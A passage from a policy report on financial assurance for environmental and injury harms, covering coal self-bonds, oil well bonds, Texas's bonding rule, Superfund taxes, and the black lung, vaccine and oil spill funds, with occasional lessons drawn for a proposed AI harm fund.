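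These weaknesses help explain why Appalachian Voices found in 2021 that bonds in the eastern coalfields covered only 39% to 51% of the estimated cleanup cost. Pools could have covered some of the rest if a few companies had failed, but could hardly have done so if the whole industry had collapsed. Pennsylvania began to abandon its pool in 2001, when it started requiring bonds based on the full cost of restoring each mine.

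### Self-bonds and the coal bankruptcies

The 1977 law also lets states accept self-bonds. Of the energy and mineral industries whose federal assurance rules GAO had reviewed by 2018, only coal mining could use self-bonds.

A company can qualify with a good credit rating or by passing two accounting tests. The tests require total liabilities of no more than 2.5 times net worth and current assets of at least 1.2 times current liabilities. The first test depends heavily on the value of the company's coal, which is hard to know because mines are rarely sold.

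For example, a company with $14 billion of assets and $10 billion of liabilities has a net worth of $4 billion and just passes the first test. If its assets lose 10% of their value, the ratio rises to 3.8 and the company should fail, but it may still pass if it has not yet recorded the loss. Peabody Energy, then the largest American coal producer, cut the book value of its land and coal from $10.3 billion to $3.8 billion after its bankruptcy, as Cohn reports. Regulators had used the earlier values when they allowed it to self-bond.

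Companies could also qualify on the accounts of a subsidiary. The parent companies of Peabody and Arch Coal did not qualify themselves, so subsidiaries that looked healthier guaranteed the bonds. But the parents had pledged those subsidiaries as security for their debts, and the subsidiaries entered bankruptcy alongside their parents. In 2015 Wyoming's regulator made Peabody promise to notify it before borrowing against certain assets of the subsidiary, but this gave the regulator no claim on those assets.

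Alpha Natural Resources filed for bankruptcy in August 2015, followed by Arch in January 2016 and Peabody in April. Together they had about $2.3 billion in self-bonds. Earth Track's *Self-Bonding in an Era of Coal Bankruptcy* counted $3.86 billion outstanding nationwide, with bankrupt companies accounting for $2.4 billion, or 62%. A state that had accepted self-bonds from several companies had spread its risk very little, because the same fall in coal demand hurt them all.

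Once a company no longer qualified to self-bond, regulators could demand replacement bonds, often due within 90 days. But a struggling company needs cash as collateral for those bonds, so the demand can hasten its bankruptcy. Alpha cited such demands from Wyoming and West Virginia when it filed for bankruptcy. A regulator that waits avoids hastening the failure but may have nothing to collect if the company fails anyway.

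Bankruptcy then strengthened the companies' bargaining position. The law prohibits mining without sufficient assurance, but closing the mines might have led to liquidation and left the states with the whole cleanup bill. All three companies therefore continued mining during the proceedings without replacing most of their self-bonds. They agreed to replace all of them only as part of their plans for leaving bankruptcy.

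This ended better than many had feared. During 2016 and 2017, major coal operators in the Powder River Basin of Wyoming and Montana replaced $2.5 billion of self-bonds, mostly with surety bonds. In Colorado, New Mexico, North Dakota and Wyoming, self-bonds fell from about $2.6 billion in 2015 to $577 million in early 2018. Most of the remaining self-bonds came from power companies and cooperatives with good credit ratings.

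The mining industry defends self-bonding partly by pointing to this outcome. A spokesman for the National Mining Association told Courthouse News that GAO had not cited any self-bonded company that defaulted on its restoration obligation. This is a reasonable point, since a bankrupt company does not always abandon its mines. Self-bonds also cost the operator nothing, which leaves it more money for restoration and other work.

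But three large companies are too few to show that the practice is safe. If each had a one-in-three chance of liquidation, independent of the others, there would still be a 30% chance that all three survived. Because they faced the same market, they were more likely to all survive or all fail. They also survived partly because their mines were still worth operating, which may no longer be true if coal demand falls further.

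The association also argued that ending self-bonds would put a greater burden on sureties. Cohn's evidence from 2016 and 2017 suggests that sureties could bear this burden for large companies, because they took on billions of dollars of extra bonds and asked Peabody for less collateral than its managers had expected. But the failures of the 1980s are a reason for caution, especially about small companies.

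In 2016 the federal mining regulator advised states not to accept new self-bonds, but it withdrew the advice the following year. GAO then suggested that Congress abolish self-bonds. A 2024 House bill would have done so but never left committee, and Congress had still not acted by February 2026.

An AI harm fund would be doing the same thing if it accepted a frontier developer's balance sheet as proof that the developer can pay. The developer might pass any financial test until an accident, which could cut the company's value and create the claims at the same time.

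### Bonds for oil and gas wells

Oil and gas operators on federal land have had to post bonds for decades. The usual problem was that the bonds were too small. In 1951, the Bureau of Land Management (BLM), which manages these wells, set the minimum bond at $25,000 for all of an operator's wells in one state and $150,000 for all of its wells nationwide. In 1960, it set the minimum for a single lease at $10,000. None of these figures rose with inflation, the number of wells or their depth.

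In 2018, the Bureau of Land Management (BLM) held bonds averaging $2,122 per well, slightly less than it had held ten years earlier, according to GAO's *Oil and Gas* (2019). When the bureau later revised its rules, it estimated that plugging a well and restoring the site cost an average of $71,000. The 2018 bonds would cover about 3% of that. GAO judged that 84% of the bonds it could match to wells were probably too small to pay for restoring all the wells they covered. Between July 2017 and April 2019, the bureau identified 89 new orphaned wells, which have no solvent owner and no bond large enough to pay for plugging them and restoring the site.

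The largest operators had the least bond money per well. The average nationwide bond covered 295 wells and provided $671 for each, according to BLM figures cited by Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Plugging all 295 at the average cost would take about $21 million, but the bond would provide only about $198,000. *Managing Environmental Liability*, a study published by the research institute Resources for the Future, found that bonds required under state rules were often too small as well. In 11 of the 13 states it studied, they fell short of the average amount the state had spent to plug an orphaned well.

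In April 2024 the BLM raised the minimum bond to $150,000 for a lease and $500,000 for a state, and abolished nationwide bonds. At $71,000 a well, the new lease bond would pay to clean up two wells and the statewide bond seven. The increase was large, but an operator with 100 wells in a state could still meet the minimum with a bond covering 7% of the expected cleanup cost.

The Bureau of Land Management first gave operators with older bonds until June 2026 to increase their statewide bonds. Its *Extension of phase-in deadline for federal onshore oil and gas statewide bonds* then moved the deadline to June 2027, the same as for lease bonds.

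On 24 June 2026 the bureau proposed restoring the old minimums, which would lower the statewide figure from $500,000 to $25,000 (Sabin Center for Climate Change Law, *DOI Proposes Rule Modifying the Oil and Gas Leasing Rule*, 2026). It also asked whether to bring back nationwide bonds. Comments closed on 24 August, and the proposal does not appear to be final yet. If it becomes final before June 2027, many operators will never have had to post the higher amounts.

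The Bureau of Land Management's *Oil and Gas Leasing* (2026) argues that high minimums tie up capital that companies could use to drill. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy (2026), which represents small businesses within the federal government, small operators had complained that the 2024 levels were a serious financial barrier and that the surety market did not solve the problem. *Error in a Recent BLM Lease Sale Has Wyoming Residents Concerned* (Bolster, 2026) reported in September that ranchers in Wyoming were unhappy about the proposed cut.

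Instead of high minimums, the bureau would rely on reviewing each bond, normally every five years. Its staff can demand more from risky operators, and a newer policy requires a bond for the full liability when more than half of an operator's wells are idle. In principle, reviews are better than a flat minimum because they can account for the wells and the company. But the bureau could already raise individual bonds when GAO found most of them at the old minimum. The newer policy has stricter deadlines and a standard scoring system, so the reviews may work better now. Even so, they would often require more money from a company already in trouble, the same difficulty coal regulators faced with self-bonds.

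The bureau expects the lower minimums to save operators $7.4 million to $15.2 million a year and to cost the bureau and the public $1.3 million to $3.0 million. That forecast, which WORC's *BLM Oil and Gas Rule Revision* quotes from the bureau's economic analysis, leaves out the value of 1,440 to 2,400 days of environmental harm from unplugged wells. The case for the change depends on whether smaller bonds lead operators to abandon more wells. At $71,000 a well, roughly 100 to 210 more abandoned wells a year would cancel out the savings. That is only one or two in every thousand of the about 91,000 federal wells capable of production.

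### Selling old wells to weak companies

An operator can also escape the cost of plugging a well by selling it. Suppose an old well will earn $10,000 a year for three more years and then cost $71,000 to plug. Ignoring interest, it is worth minus $41,000 to a company that will still be solvent when the well has to be plugged.

A company with few assets might instead collect the $30,000, forfeit a $2,122 bond and leave the well unplugged, which makes the well worth almost $28,000 to that company. The strong company could give the well away, or even pay the weak one to take it, and both would gain. Their combined gain is about $69,000, which is the part of the plugging cost that the bond does not cover. The weak company is judgment-proof, so by selling to it the strong company can avoid a bill it could have paid.

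Sales can have a better purpose, because a small company with lower running costs may keep a marginal well profitable for longer. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) examines both explanations using records of hundreds of thousands of wells in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas from 1992 to 2023.

About 8% of the wells studied changed operators in a typical year, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026). Low-value wells changed hands more often, and usually went to a company smaller than the seller. Among wells that had stopped producing, those that had been transferred were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged five years later than those that had stayed with their operator. The gap was wider for small buyers. Wells that large companies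 sold to small ones were about 9 points less likely to have been plugged than wells that large companies kept. For sales from one small company to another, the difference was about 13 points.

Transferred wells produced about as much as others overall. Those that went to small companies produced less but were more likely to remain in production, which somewhat supports the cost-cutting explanation. Sellers may also have chosen to sell wells that would have been difficult for any owner to plug, so the transfers may not explain the whole difference in plugging. Still, if better management were the only motive for sales, it is hard to see why wells that had already stopped producing would so often remain unplugged.

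A regulator can respond by requiring a bond for the full cost of cleanup before it approves a transfer. It can also keep the seller liable if the buyer defaults, which gives the seller a reason to check that the buyer can pay. Federal rules do this for offshore wells.

### What happened when Texas required bonds

The best evidence that assurance changes companies' behavior comes from Texas. In June 2001 the state passed a law requiring all oil and gas operators to provide financial security; a 1991 rule had covered only some. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) used the way the law took effect to estimate its effects on companies, production and pollution.

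A Texas oil or gas operator could post an individual bond of $2 per foot of well depth or a blanket bond for all its wells. The blanket bond was $25,000 for up to 10 wells, $50,000 for 11 to 99 and $250,000 for 100 or more, according to the House Research Organization's *Amending financial security requirements for oil and gas well operators* (2003), an analysis for state legislators. A company with a clean record could instead pay a $1,000 annual fee if it could not find a reasonably priced bond. Supporters of a later bill complained that only a handful of applicants had used this option.

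These sums were small compared with the cost of plugging many wells, but large for many of the companies. A fifth of Texas operators earned less than about $27,000 a year in revenue, in 2010 dollars. Operators had to persuade a surety to take the risk, though they did not need the whole bond in cash. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that sureties base their premiums partly on an operator's safety record and its ability to pay for environmental damage.

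The Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas in Texas, assigns each operator a month in which to renew its annual license. From March 2002, an operator had to provide the bond at its next renewal, so deadlines ranged from March 2002 to February 2003. Operators could not choose their month, and Boomhower found no significant difference in average output or number of leases between the monthly groups. He could therefore compare bonded and unbonded operators that faced the same oil prices at the same time.

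To measure exit from the industry, Boomhower tested whether the share of companies failing to renew jumped when the rule began, after allowing for oil prices and the time of year. The share rose by about 5 to 7 percentage points, from around 10%. The table gives exit rates from a separate calculation in Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"*. Each year runs from March to the following February.

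| Size of operator | 2001 | 2002 (bonds begin) | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

Exits rose sharply among small companies but barely changed among the largest. Exits then fell below their 2001 level, so some of the companies that left in 2002 might have closed within a year or two anyway.

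Among the smallest 80% of companies, those that stayed cut their oil and gas output by about 5% when they became bonded. Boomhower repeated the test for license renewals in the three years before and the three years after the rule took effect. Output then fell by only about 1%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, so renewal itself probably did not cause the larger drop.

Among the smallest 60% of companies, 15.6% of leases also moved to an unrelated operator in the year the rule took effect, compared with 9.0% in adjacent years. Most of the production these companies lost went to larger companies with better environmental records. In the 2026 study of well sales, by contrast, low-value wells tended to move to smaller companies. A bond requirement can reverse that pattern because it makes a financially weak company pay for some of the risk it takes on.

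The rule greatly reduced the number of orphaned wells. Before it, companies leaving the industry orphaned about 8 wells for every 100 leases they had operated. The rate fell to about 2.5 among companies that left from March 2003 onward, all of which had faced the requirement. The total fell from about 16 orphaned wells a month to about 3. After giving more weight to companies with more leases, Boomhower estimated a 65% reduction.

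The records omit some wells that the state had already plugged by 2014. The state had had more time to plug older wells, so the omission probably makes the reduction look smaller than it was. On the other hand, a company could avoid orphaning a well by selling it, and the buyer might have abandoned it years later.

Violations of rules on water protection and well plugging fell by about a quarter overall and by a third among the smallest 80% of operators. The largest operators showed no clear change. Well blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases of oil or gas, fell by 69% relative to the number of active drilling rigs.

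The evidence on blowouts is weaker. Boomhower had to use statewide totals, so he could not compare bonded with unbonded companies in the same month. He also measured violations and blowouts from the passage of the law in June 2001, before companies had to post bonds. But other rule changes in Texas at the time were mostly procedural and are unlikely to explain such large improvements.

Louisiana has a similar industry but did not introduce the Texas rule, so it provided another check. Compared with Louisiana, the exit rate in Texas rose by 7.5 percentage points and blowouts fell by 51%. The share of departing companies that left any orphaned wells fell by 4.6 points, almost the same as the estimate from Texas alone. The estimate for output was too imprecise to be useful, ranging from a 17% decrease to a 3% increase.

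The study can't fully separate two reasons for the improvement. Some operators probably became more careful, while others with poor records left. Either change would benefit the public, but the departures also meant that some small businesses closed. Boomhower suggests that part of the lost production was worth less than the environmental damage it would have caused.

He valued the damage from an average orphaned well at about $119,900 in 2012 dollars, of which $109,000 was for the risk of contaminating groundwater. At that value, 13 fewer orphaned wells a month would save about $19 million a year, or about $1.3 million if we count only the state's plugging costs. The groundwater figure depends largely on a survey that asked households what they would pay to prevent contamination, so the $19 million estimate is much less reliable than the fall in orphaned wells.

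Texas achieved these changes with bonds that were often too small to pay for the cleanup. Such a bond can still improve behavior if the company cares about losing it or has to satisfy a surety. But the incentive weakens as a company adds wells under the same blanket bond. The $250,000 bond came to $2,500 a well for a company with 100 wells and $250 a well for a company with 1,000.

This may help explain why Texas still has a serious problem with orphaned wells. *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (Insurance Journal, April 2026) reported a record backlog of more than 11,000 orphaned wells, with another 159,000 inactive. *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars as numbers, depths, and costs rise* (Cowan, 2026) reported that the state's estimated bill for plugging and cleaning up orphaned wells had reached $202 million. Cowan attributes the increase to more wells, deeper wells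 and higher prices for the work.

Texas producers reply that bonds were only meant to pay part of the cost. In a booklet on financial assurance, their trade association points out that bond revenue is one of more than 20 sources of money for the state's cleanup fund, and that most of the money comes from industry fees and taxes (TIPRO, 2023). This is a fair description of the system, so a low bond does not by itself prove that taxpayers will pay. But Cowan finds that taxpayers are bearing a growing share of the cost, so the industry's other contributions have not kept up either.

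## Keeping contributions coming: Superfund and other levies

A bond or trust secures cleanup money from the company responsible for the damage. At many old toxic sites that company is gone, so other companies or taxpayers have to pay. Superfund, the American program for cleaning up the most contaminated land, began with taxes on industry. Congress let them expire at the end of 1995, and none took effect again until July 2022.

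### How Superfund works

Congress created Superfund in 1980, after severe contamination was discovered at places such as Love Canal in New York. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs the program. The law makes a wide range of companies liable for cleanup, including past and current owners of a site, businesses that sent waste there and transporters that chose the site (Congressional Research Service, *Federal Environmental Remediation Under the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act*, 2025).

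Courts have interpreted this liability very broadly. According to GAO's *Superfund* (2008), a company can be liable without negligence and for waste it dumped before the law existed. If nobody can divide the harm between polluters, one of them may have to pay for the whole cleanup. Suppose five companies shared a dump that will cost $50 million to clean up, and four have since dissolved. The fifth may owe all $50 million even if it brought only a tenth of the waste.

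EPA can order a company to do the work, or do the work itself and recover the cost. A company that ignores an order may also owe damages of up to three times what EPA spends as a result. For the company in the example, refusing could raise its bill from $50 million to $200 million.

The trust fund pays for cleanup when polluters are missing or insolvent, but it also helps EPA deal with solvent ones. The agency has found that companies may be more willing to settle when EPA has money to start the cleanup itself, because they expect to lose a later lawsuit and pay more. An empty fund therefore also weakens the liability rules.

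Under those rules, companies and other parties committed about $52.5 billion to site work and repayments from 1980 to September 2025, according to EPA's *Superfund Remedial Annual Accomplishments Metrics Fiscal Year 2025*. Much of this is for work that companies agreed to do themselves, so that money never passed through the fund.

EPA keeps some settlement money in separate accounts and can generally spend it only at the site named in the settlement. The accounts held about $3.7 billion at the end of fiscal year 2025 (September 2025), but more than half of the 1,343 sites on the national priority list did not have one, according to EPA's *Fiscal Year 2027 Justification of Appropriation Estimates for the Committee on Appropriations* (2026). As with mine bonds, the total can be large even when some sites have no money.

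### The original taxes

By 1995 industry was paying three taxes into the fund, which the Congressional Research Service's *The Hazardous Substance Superfund Trust Fund* (2025) describes:

- 9.7 cents a barrel on crude oil and imported petroleum products
- between $0.22 and $4.87 a ton on 42 basic chemicals, with a related tax on imported products made from them
- 0.12% of a corporation's taxable income above $2 million a year, under a special definition of income

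Supporters argued that these taxes made potential polluters contribute while they still had money. Opponents replied that a company paid the same whether or not it had contaminated anything, and that a careful company could pay both the tax and the full cost of cleaning up its own site. Both points are fair, because the taxes could raise money for sites with no surviving polluter but, like the fuel taxes Boyd criticised, did not reward care. The corporate income tax even applied to companies that used no hazardous substances.

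The taxes also had end dates. GAO's figures show an early gap in fiscal 1986, when tax revenue fell to $25 million from $464 million the year before, in 2007 dollars. The fund was almost empty, and later in 1986 Congress extended the taxes and added new ones. When the taxes next expired, at the end of 1995, the fund held several billion dollars, which probably made renewal seem less urgent. Because the taxes expired automatically, opponents only had to prevent a vote to renew them.

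### What happened after the taxes lapsed

The table combines GAO's figures, in 2007 dollars, with EPA's count of sites where crews finished all physical construction (*Superfund NPL Site Cleanup Construction Completed by Fiscal Year*).

| Fiscal year | Industry taxes | General government revenue | Balance at start of year | Sites completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | $1,898 million | $321 million | $3,484 million | 68 |
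| 1997 | $93 million | $309 million | $4,739 million | 88 |
| 2000 | $6 million | $828 million | $1,773 million | 87 |
| 2002 | $8 million | $767 million | $975 million | 42 |
| 2004 | $1 million | $1,363 million | none | 40 |

Taxes supplied 68% of Superfund's revenue up to 1995 and 6% from 1996 to 2007. The small amounts of tax collected after 1996 came from audits of old returns. Between the same two periods, the share from general government revenue rose from 17% to 59%.

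The balance peaked after the taxes expired and then took about seven years to run out. Interest income also fell, from $437 million in 1996 to $41 million in 2004, partly because there was less money to invest, and fines and recoveries from polluters fell from $317 million to $83 million.

EPA could spend only what Congress appropriated each year, however much the fund held, so losing the taxes did not automatically reduce spending. But once general revenue paid for most of the program, Superfund had to compete with other federal programs for money. Its annual appropriation fell from about $2 billion in fiscal 1999 to $1.1 billion in 2013, in 2013 dollars, according to GAO's *Superfund* (2015).

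The lapse in the taxes does not explain the timing of the cleanup slowdown very well. Crews completed 85 to 88 sites a year from 1997 to 2000, after the taxes had ended. The number dropped to 47 in 2001, when the fund still had money.

GAO's 2015 figures suggest that lack of money was only part of the cause. Between 1999 and 2013, EPA's cleanup spending at nonfederal sites fell from about $0.7 billion to $0.4 billion a year. The number of cleanup projects finished at these sites fell by 37%, roughly in line with spending, but the number of sites completed fell by 84%. One site may need several projects, and officials told GAO that the remaining sites were more complex and expensive than earlier ones.

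By 2021 the lack of money was holding up work. EPA had 37 sites ready for construction that year but could not pay to start any of them. In December it announced a plan to clear a backlog of 49 sites, some of which had waited more than five years, according to ENR's *EPA Allocates $1B in New Federal Funds for Superfund Projects*.

### The taxes return

Congress revived the chemical taxes in the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021, at double the old rates. They took effect in July 2022 and will expire at the end of 2031. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 restored the petroleum tax from January 2023 at 16.4 cents a barrel. This tax has no end date, and its rate rises with inflation. Congress did not bring back the corporate income tax.

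Consumer prices had nearly doubled since 1995, so the higher chemical rates mostly made up for inflation, while the new petroleum rate fell slightly short. The chemical rates are fixed, so they will lose value again before they expire.

The first forecasts for the chemical taxes were much too high. The Congressional Research Service (2021) reported that official forecasters expected these taxes to raise $14.5 billion over fiscal years 2022 to 2031. For 2024, EPA forecast $1.69 billion from chemicals in its budget request, but the Treasury collected $557 million, about a third of that. Petroleum taxes raised $905 million, slightly more than the $858 million forecast.

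One reason may be that the government did not know how much it was taxing. The old rules let the Treasury add an imported product to the taxable list if listed chemicals made up more than 50% of its weight or value. The 2021 law lowered that threshold to 20%, which could make many more products taxable. The Congressional Research Service warned that the composition of these products might be hard to determine. A levy on AI developers would have a similar problem if it taxed something nobody had taxed before, such as the computing power used to train models.

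Total collections have since grown slowly:

| Fiscal year | Collected |
|---|---|
| 2023 | $1.44 billion |
| 2024 | $1.46 billion |
| 2025 | $1.61 billion |
| 2026 (forecast) | $1.71 billion |

The petroleum tax applied to only nine months of fiscal 2023. The forecasts have also improved, since the Treasury had expected $1.59 billion for 2025. But the old taxes raised $1.9 billion in 1995 (in 2007 dollars), or nearly $3 billion at today's prices, so the new taxes raise little more than half as much.

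### How Congress changed its own contribution

In December 2022 Congress allowed EPA to spend each year's Superfund tax receipts in the following year without a new appropriation. But that law does not protect the money Congress was already giving Superfund, and Congress has cut that money sharply.

Annual appropriations were about $1.2 billion before the taxes returned. They fell to about $537 million in fiscal 2024 and then to $282.8 million in 2026, 47% less than the year before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Environmental Protection Agency FY2026 Appropriations* (2026). The White House has asked for $290 million for 2027.

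Superfund has about $1.9 billion of new money for 2026, including $1.61 billion in tax receipts. That is only $0.7 billion more than the old appropriation, before adjusting for inflation. About 57 cents of each tax dollar has therefore replaced general revenue, and the other 43 cents has increased Superfund's budget. People who think industry should pay for the cleanup can reasonably consider this a success, but those who expected the taxes to speed it up got less than half of the revenue as additional funding.

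The increase in cleanup work came mainly from a one-time $3.5 billion in general revenue that the 2021 law also gave Superfund. New construction projects, including those run by companies and other federal agencies, rose from 56 in fiscal 2021 to 115 in 2022, before the taxes had raised much. EPA reported no unfunded sites in 2022 or 2023 and was able to fund construction at all sites in 2024. Only 69 projects started in fiscal 2025. By October 2025, EPA had only $46 million of the $3.5 billion left to commit, according to a budget document reproduced in OpenOMB's *Hazardous Substance Superfund*.

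Construction completions have not recovered. Crews finished construction at nine sites in 2022, four in 2023 and one in 2025. Large cleanups take years, so the recent money could still lead to more completions, but the remaining sites are harder than many of those finished in the 1990s.

EPA also has trouble spending what it receives. It entered fiscal 2026 with $1.21 billion in earlier tax receipts that it had not yet committed. In E&E News' *Superfund tax shortfall*, Susan Bodine, a former senior EPA official, said the agency should worry more about criticism for leaving money unspent. She pointed to a forecast that Superfund's total uncommitted balance would grow from $5.5 billion to $6 billion. Much of that balance is probably settlement money tied to particular sites, but the $1.21 billion is not. The availability of staff and contractors may now limit the pace of work as much as money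 does.

The revived taxes could also disappear again. Congress must vote again by 2031 to keep the chemical taxes, and a Senate bill would end the petroleum tax (Congress Docket, *A bill to amend the Internal Revenue Code of 1986 to terminate*). A permanent tax is still safer than one with an end date, because its opponents have to pass a law to stop it. The separate barrel tax for oil spills lapsed from 1994 to 2006 (Congressional Research Service, *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax*, 2025).

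### The power to require money in advance

The 1980 law also gave the government a way to reduce the number of sites that would need the fund. Section 108(b) required the government to make certain kinds of facilities prove they could pay for future contamination. EPA was supposed to choose the first industries by the end of 1983, but it did not do so until 2009, after environmental groups sued. It chose hardrock mining, which covers metals such as gold and copper but not coal.

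In January 2017, EPA proposed a rule that would have required 221 mines and processing plants to provide a total of about $7.1 billion in financial assurance. The agency estimated that the rule would cost the industry $111 million to $171 million a year. It also estimated that the government would save $511 million to $527 million over 34 years, or about $15 million a year, because companies would pay for cleanups that Superfund would otherwise finance.

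In December 2017, under a new administration, EPA decided not to issue the rule. It said that modern mining practices and existing state and federal requirements had made it much less likely that taxpayers would have to pay. Mining companies had argued that they would be paying twice, since many already posted bonds for restoring their land. Environmental groups answered that those bonds often did not cover spills or polluted groundwater.

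The groups challenged the decision and lost. In *Idaho Conservation League v. Wheeler* (2019), the federal appeals court in Washington accepted EPA's view that "risk" in section 108(b) meant financial risk to taxpayers and did not have to include risks to health and the environment. It also found that EPA had given adequate reasons for withdrawing the rule. By the end of 2020, EPA had decided against similar rules for power plants, chemical manufacturers, and makers of petroleum and coal products.

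EPA estimated that the mining rule would cost the industry at least seven times what it would save the government. That saving includes only cleanup costs that would shift from taxpayers to companies, not the benefit of any contamination that mines would prevent because they had to satisfy an insurer or surety. This benefit could be large, since bonds in Texas led to far fewer abandoned wells even though they were too small to pay for all the plugging. But mines differ enough from wells that nobody can say whether it would have made up the difference between the rule's cost and its savings.

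### Two other funds that depend on levies

Superfund pays for land. Two other American funds use industry taxes to compensate people, and have had opposite results.

| | Black Lung Disability Trust Fund | Vaccine Injury Compensation Trust Fund |
|---|---|---|
| End date for the current tax | None since October 2022 | None since August 1993 |
| Basis of the tax | Tons of coal sold | Diseases each dose prevents |
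| Is the paying industry shrinking? | Yes | Not for most of the fund's history |
| Claims | Congress has tightened and loosened the rules | Almost half of decided claims have succeeded |
| Financial result | Billions of dollars of debt | A surplus of more than $4 billion |

### Black lung: a shrinking industry and an old debt

Congress created the Black Lung Disability Trust Fund in 1978. It pays coal miners disabled by lung disease, and their survivors, when no solvent employer is responsible. Companies pay $1.10 per ton of coal from underground mines and 55 cents per ton from surface mines, up to 4.4% of the sale price.

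Revenue from this tax depends on current production, while the claims come from dust that miners breathed decades earlier. Generous eligibility rules in the late 1970s brought in many old claims at once. The tax did not raise enough to pay them, so the fund borrowed from the Treasury, and then borrowed more to cover the interest. Congress made claims harder to win in 1981 but did not remove the debt.

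In 2008 Congress wrote off about $6.5 billion of the fund's debt. The fund soon needed to borrow again, and GAO reported in 2018 that the fund had borrowed about $1.3 billion in one year to repay earlier loans. GAO also projected that the debt could exceed $15 billion by 2050 if the tax fell as scheduled.

The tax fell by more than half at the start of 2019. Congress restored the old rates for 2020 and 2021, let them drop again for nine months of 2022, and then made the higher rates permanent in the same law that revived the Superfund petroleum tax. Apart from these cuts, the underground rate has stayed at $1.10 since 1986, so inflation has removed almost two-thirds of its value.

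American coal output also fell from about 1.17 billion tons in 2008 to about 0.51 billion in 2024, so even a constant tax per ton would raise roughly 56% less. The disease has not declined with production. Federal researchers reported in 2018 that one in five long-serving miners in central Appalachia showed signs of it. In 2010 Congress also made it easier for miners with at least 15 years of underground work to prove their claims.

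Bankruptcies then moved more of the cost to the fund. Large coal companies could insure themselves against black lung claims, much as they could self-bond for restoring mines. GAO reported in 2020 that three of them, including Alpha Natural Resources, went bankrupt and left the fund with an estimated $865 million in liabilities. The government held about $27 million in collateral from them, or 3 cents for each dollar of those liabilities.

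Congress could charge the remaining companies more, and a bill from the Office of Senator Sanders includes a higher coal tax. But a higher rate may push weaker mines to close. It would have been better to raise the tax when the industry was large and profitable. Taxpayers would now have to provide much of the money, whatever rate Congress chose.

### Vaccines: a surplus that people interpret differently

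Congress created the vaccine injury program in 1986, when lawsuits were driving manufacturers out of the market. People who believe a covered vaccine injured them can file a claim against the government without having to prove negligence, and a judge called a special master decides it. If the injury is on an official list and began within a set time after vaccination, the program presumes that the vaccine caused it. In return, the law protects manufacturers from most lawsuits over those vaccines.

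At first, the rates of the tax that funds the program broadly reflected expected injuries. The tax was $4.56 on a dose of one combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, and 29 cents on a dose of polio vaccine. It lapsed for about seven months in 1993 before Congress made it permanent. In 1997 Congress replaced these rates with a flat 75 cents for each disease a dose prevents. The flat rate is simpler to collect, but manufacturers no longer pay less tax on vaccines that cause fewer injuries.

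By the early 2020s the fund held more than $4 billion and was paying roughly $200 million a year in compensation. Administration and legal fees aside, it could have kept paying at that rate for 20 years with no further tax.

Critics say the surplus should have gone to injured people. The law caps compensation at $250,000 for pain and suffering and $250,000 for a death. Neither figure has changed since 1986, although prices have nearly tripled. Claimants generally have only three years from their first symptoms to file. The law also limits the program to eight special masters, and many cases take years. Stanford law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom argued in 2015 that the program had become slower and more adversarial than Congress intended. A 2023 House bill would have raised both caps to $600,000, linked them to inflation and allowed five years to file, but it did not pass.

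Defenders reply that the program is still easier for claimants than an ordinary lawsuit. It usually pays claimants' lawyers even if the claim fails, as long as the claim had a reasonable basis. By 2025 it had paid more than $5 billion and compensated about 12,000 of roughly 25,000 decided claims. More than 5,000 of the dismissed claims alleged that vaccines had caused autism, a theory the special masters rejected after hearing test cases. Excluding those claims, about three-fifths of claimants succeeded. Defenders also consider a reserve sensible because a new vaccine could cause an unexpected number of injuries.

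The success rate rebuts part of the criticism, since the program does not refuse most plausible claims, but it does not justify the caps. The maximum award for pain and suffering is now worth about a third of what Congress allowed in 1986, and the fund could afford more. Even if total compensation doubled, $4 billion would last ten years without any new tax. The balance alone does not show whether the fund is adequate, because lower payments make the balance larger. An AI harm fund with fixed caps could look healthier each year for the same reason, so its caps should rise with inflation from the start.

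## Sizing a fund for rare, large accidents: oil spills and reactors

The vaccine and black lung funds pay claims every year, so their income can be compared with their spending. Funds for oil spills and reactor accidents have no such yearly check, so the government has to decide how much of a very bad accident they should cover. The American government has done this mainly by setting legal limits, some of them decades old, on what polluters and funds must pay.

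### The American oil spill fund

Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, a year after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska. The act requires the company responsible for a spill to pay for cleanup, damage to nature and economic losses such as a fisherman's lost income. The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund pays if that company is unknown, refuses to pay or has reached the legal limit of its liability. A per-barrel tax on crude oil and imported petroleum products has supplied most of the fund's money.

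The fund pays for a spill response before liability is settled. The federal official in charge can draw on it as soon as oil reaches navigable waters or seriously threatens to. According to the National Pollution Funds Center (2026), the Coast Guard office that runs the fund, the suspected polluter then has five days to deny responsibility. Advertisements inviting claims must start within 15 days. If the company refuses to handle claims, the office handles them itself and tries to recover the money.

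The act limits what a polluter owes. The operator of an offshore well must pay the whole cost of cleanup but only a fixed amount for all other damages, originally $75 million. For ships, a single limit covers both and rises with the size of the ship. The limits do not apply if the company was grossly negligent, if its violation of a federal safety rule contributed to the spill, or if it failed to report the spill or cooperate with the cleanup. States can also impose their own liability.

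Under a separate limit, the fund can pay no more than $1.5 billion for one spill, including up to $750 million for damage to natural resources. Congress wanted to prevent a single accident from emptying the fund.

The National Pollution Funds Center put the balance of the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund at $8.6 billion in May 2026. The Congressional Research Service reported $9.6 billion for September 2024, but the two figures may not count the same accounts, so the fund has not necessarily lost $1 billion. The 9-cent-a-barrel oil tax that supports the fund expired on 31 December 2025, as the IRS confirmed the following month. Congress had not renewed it by June 2026, according to The Tax Adviser.

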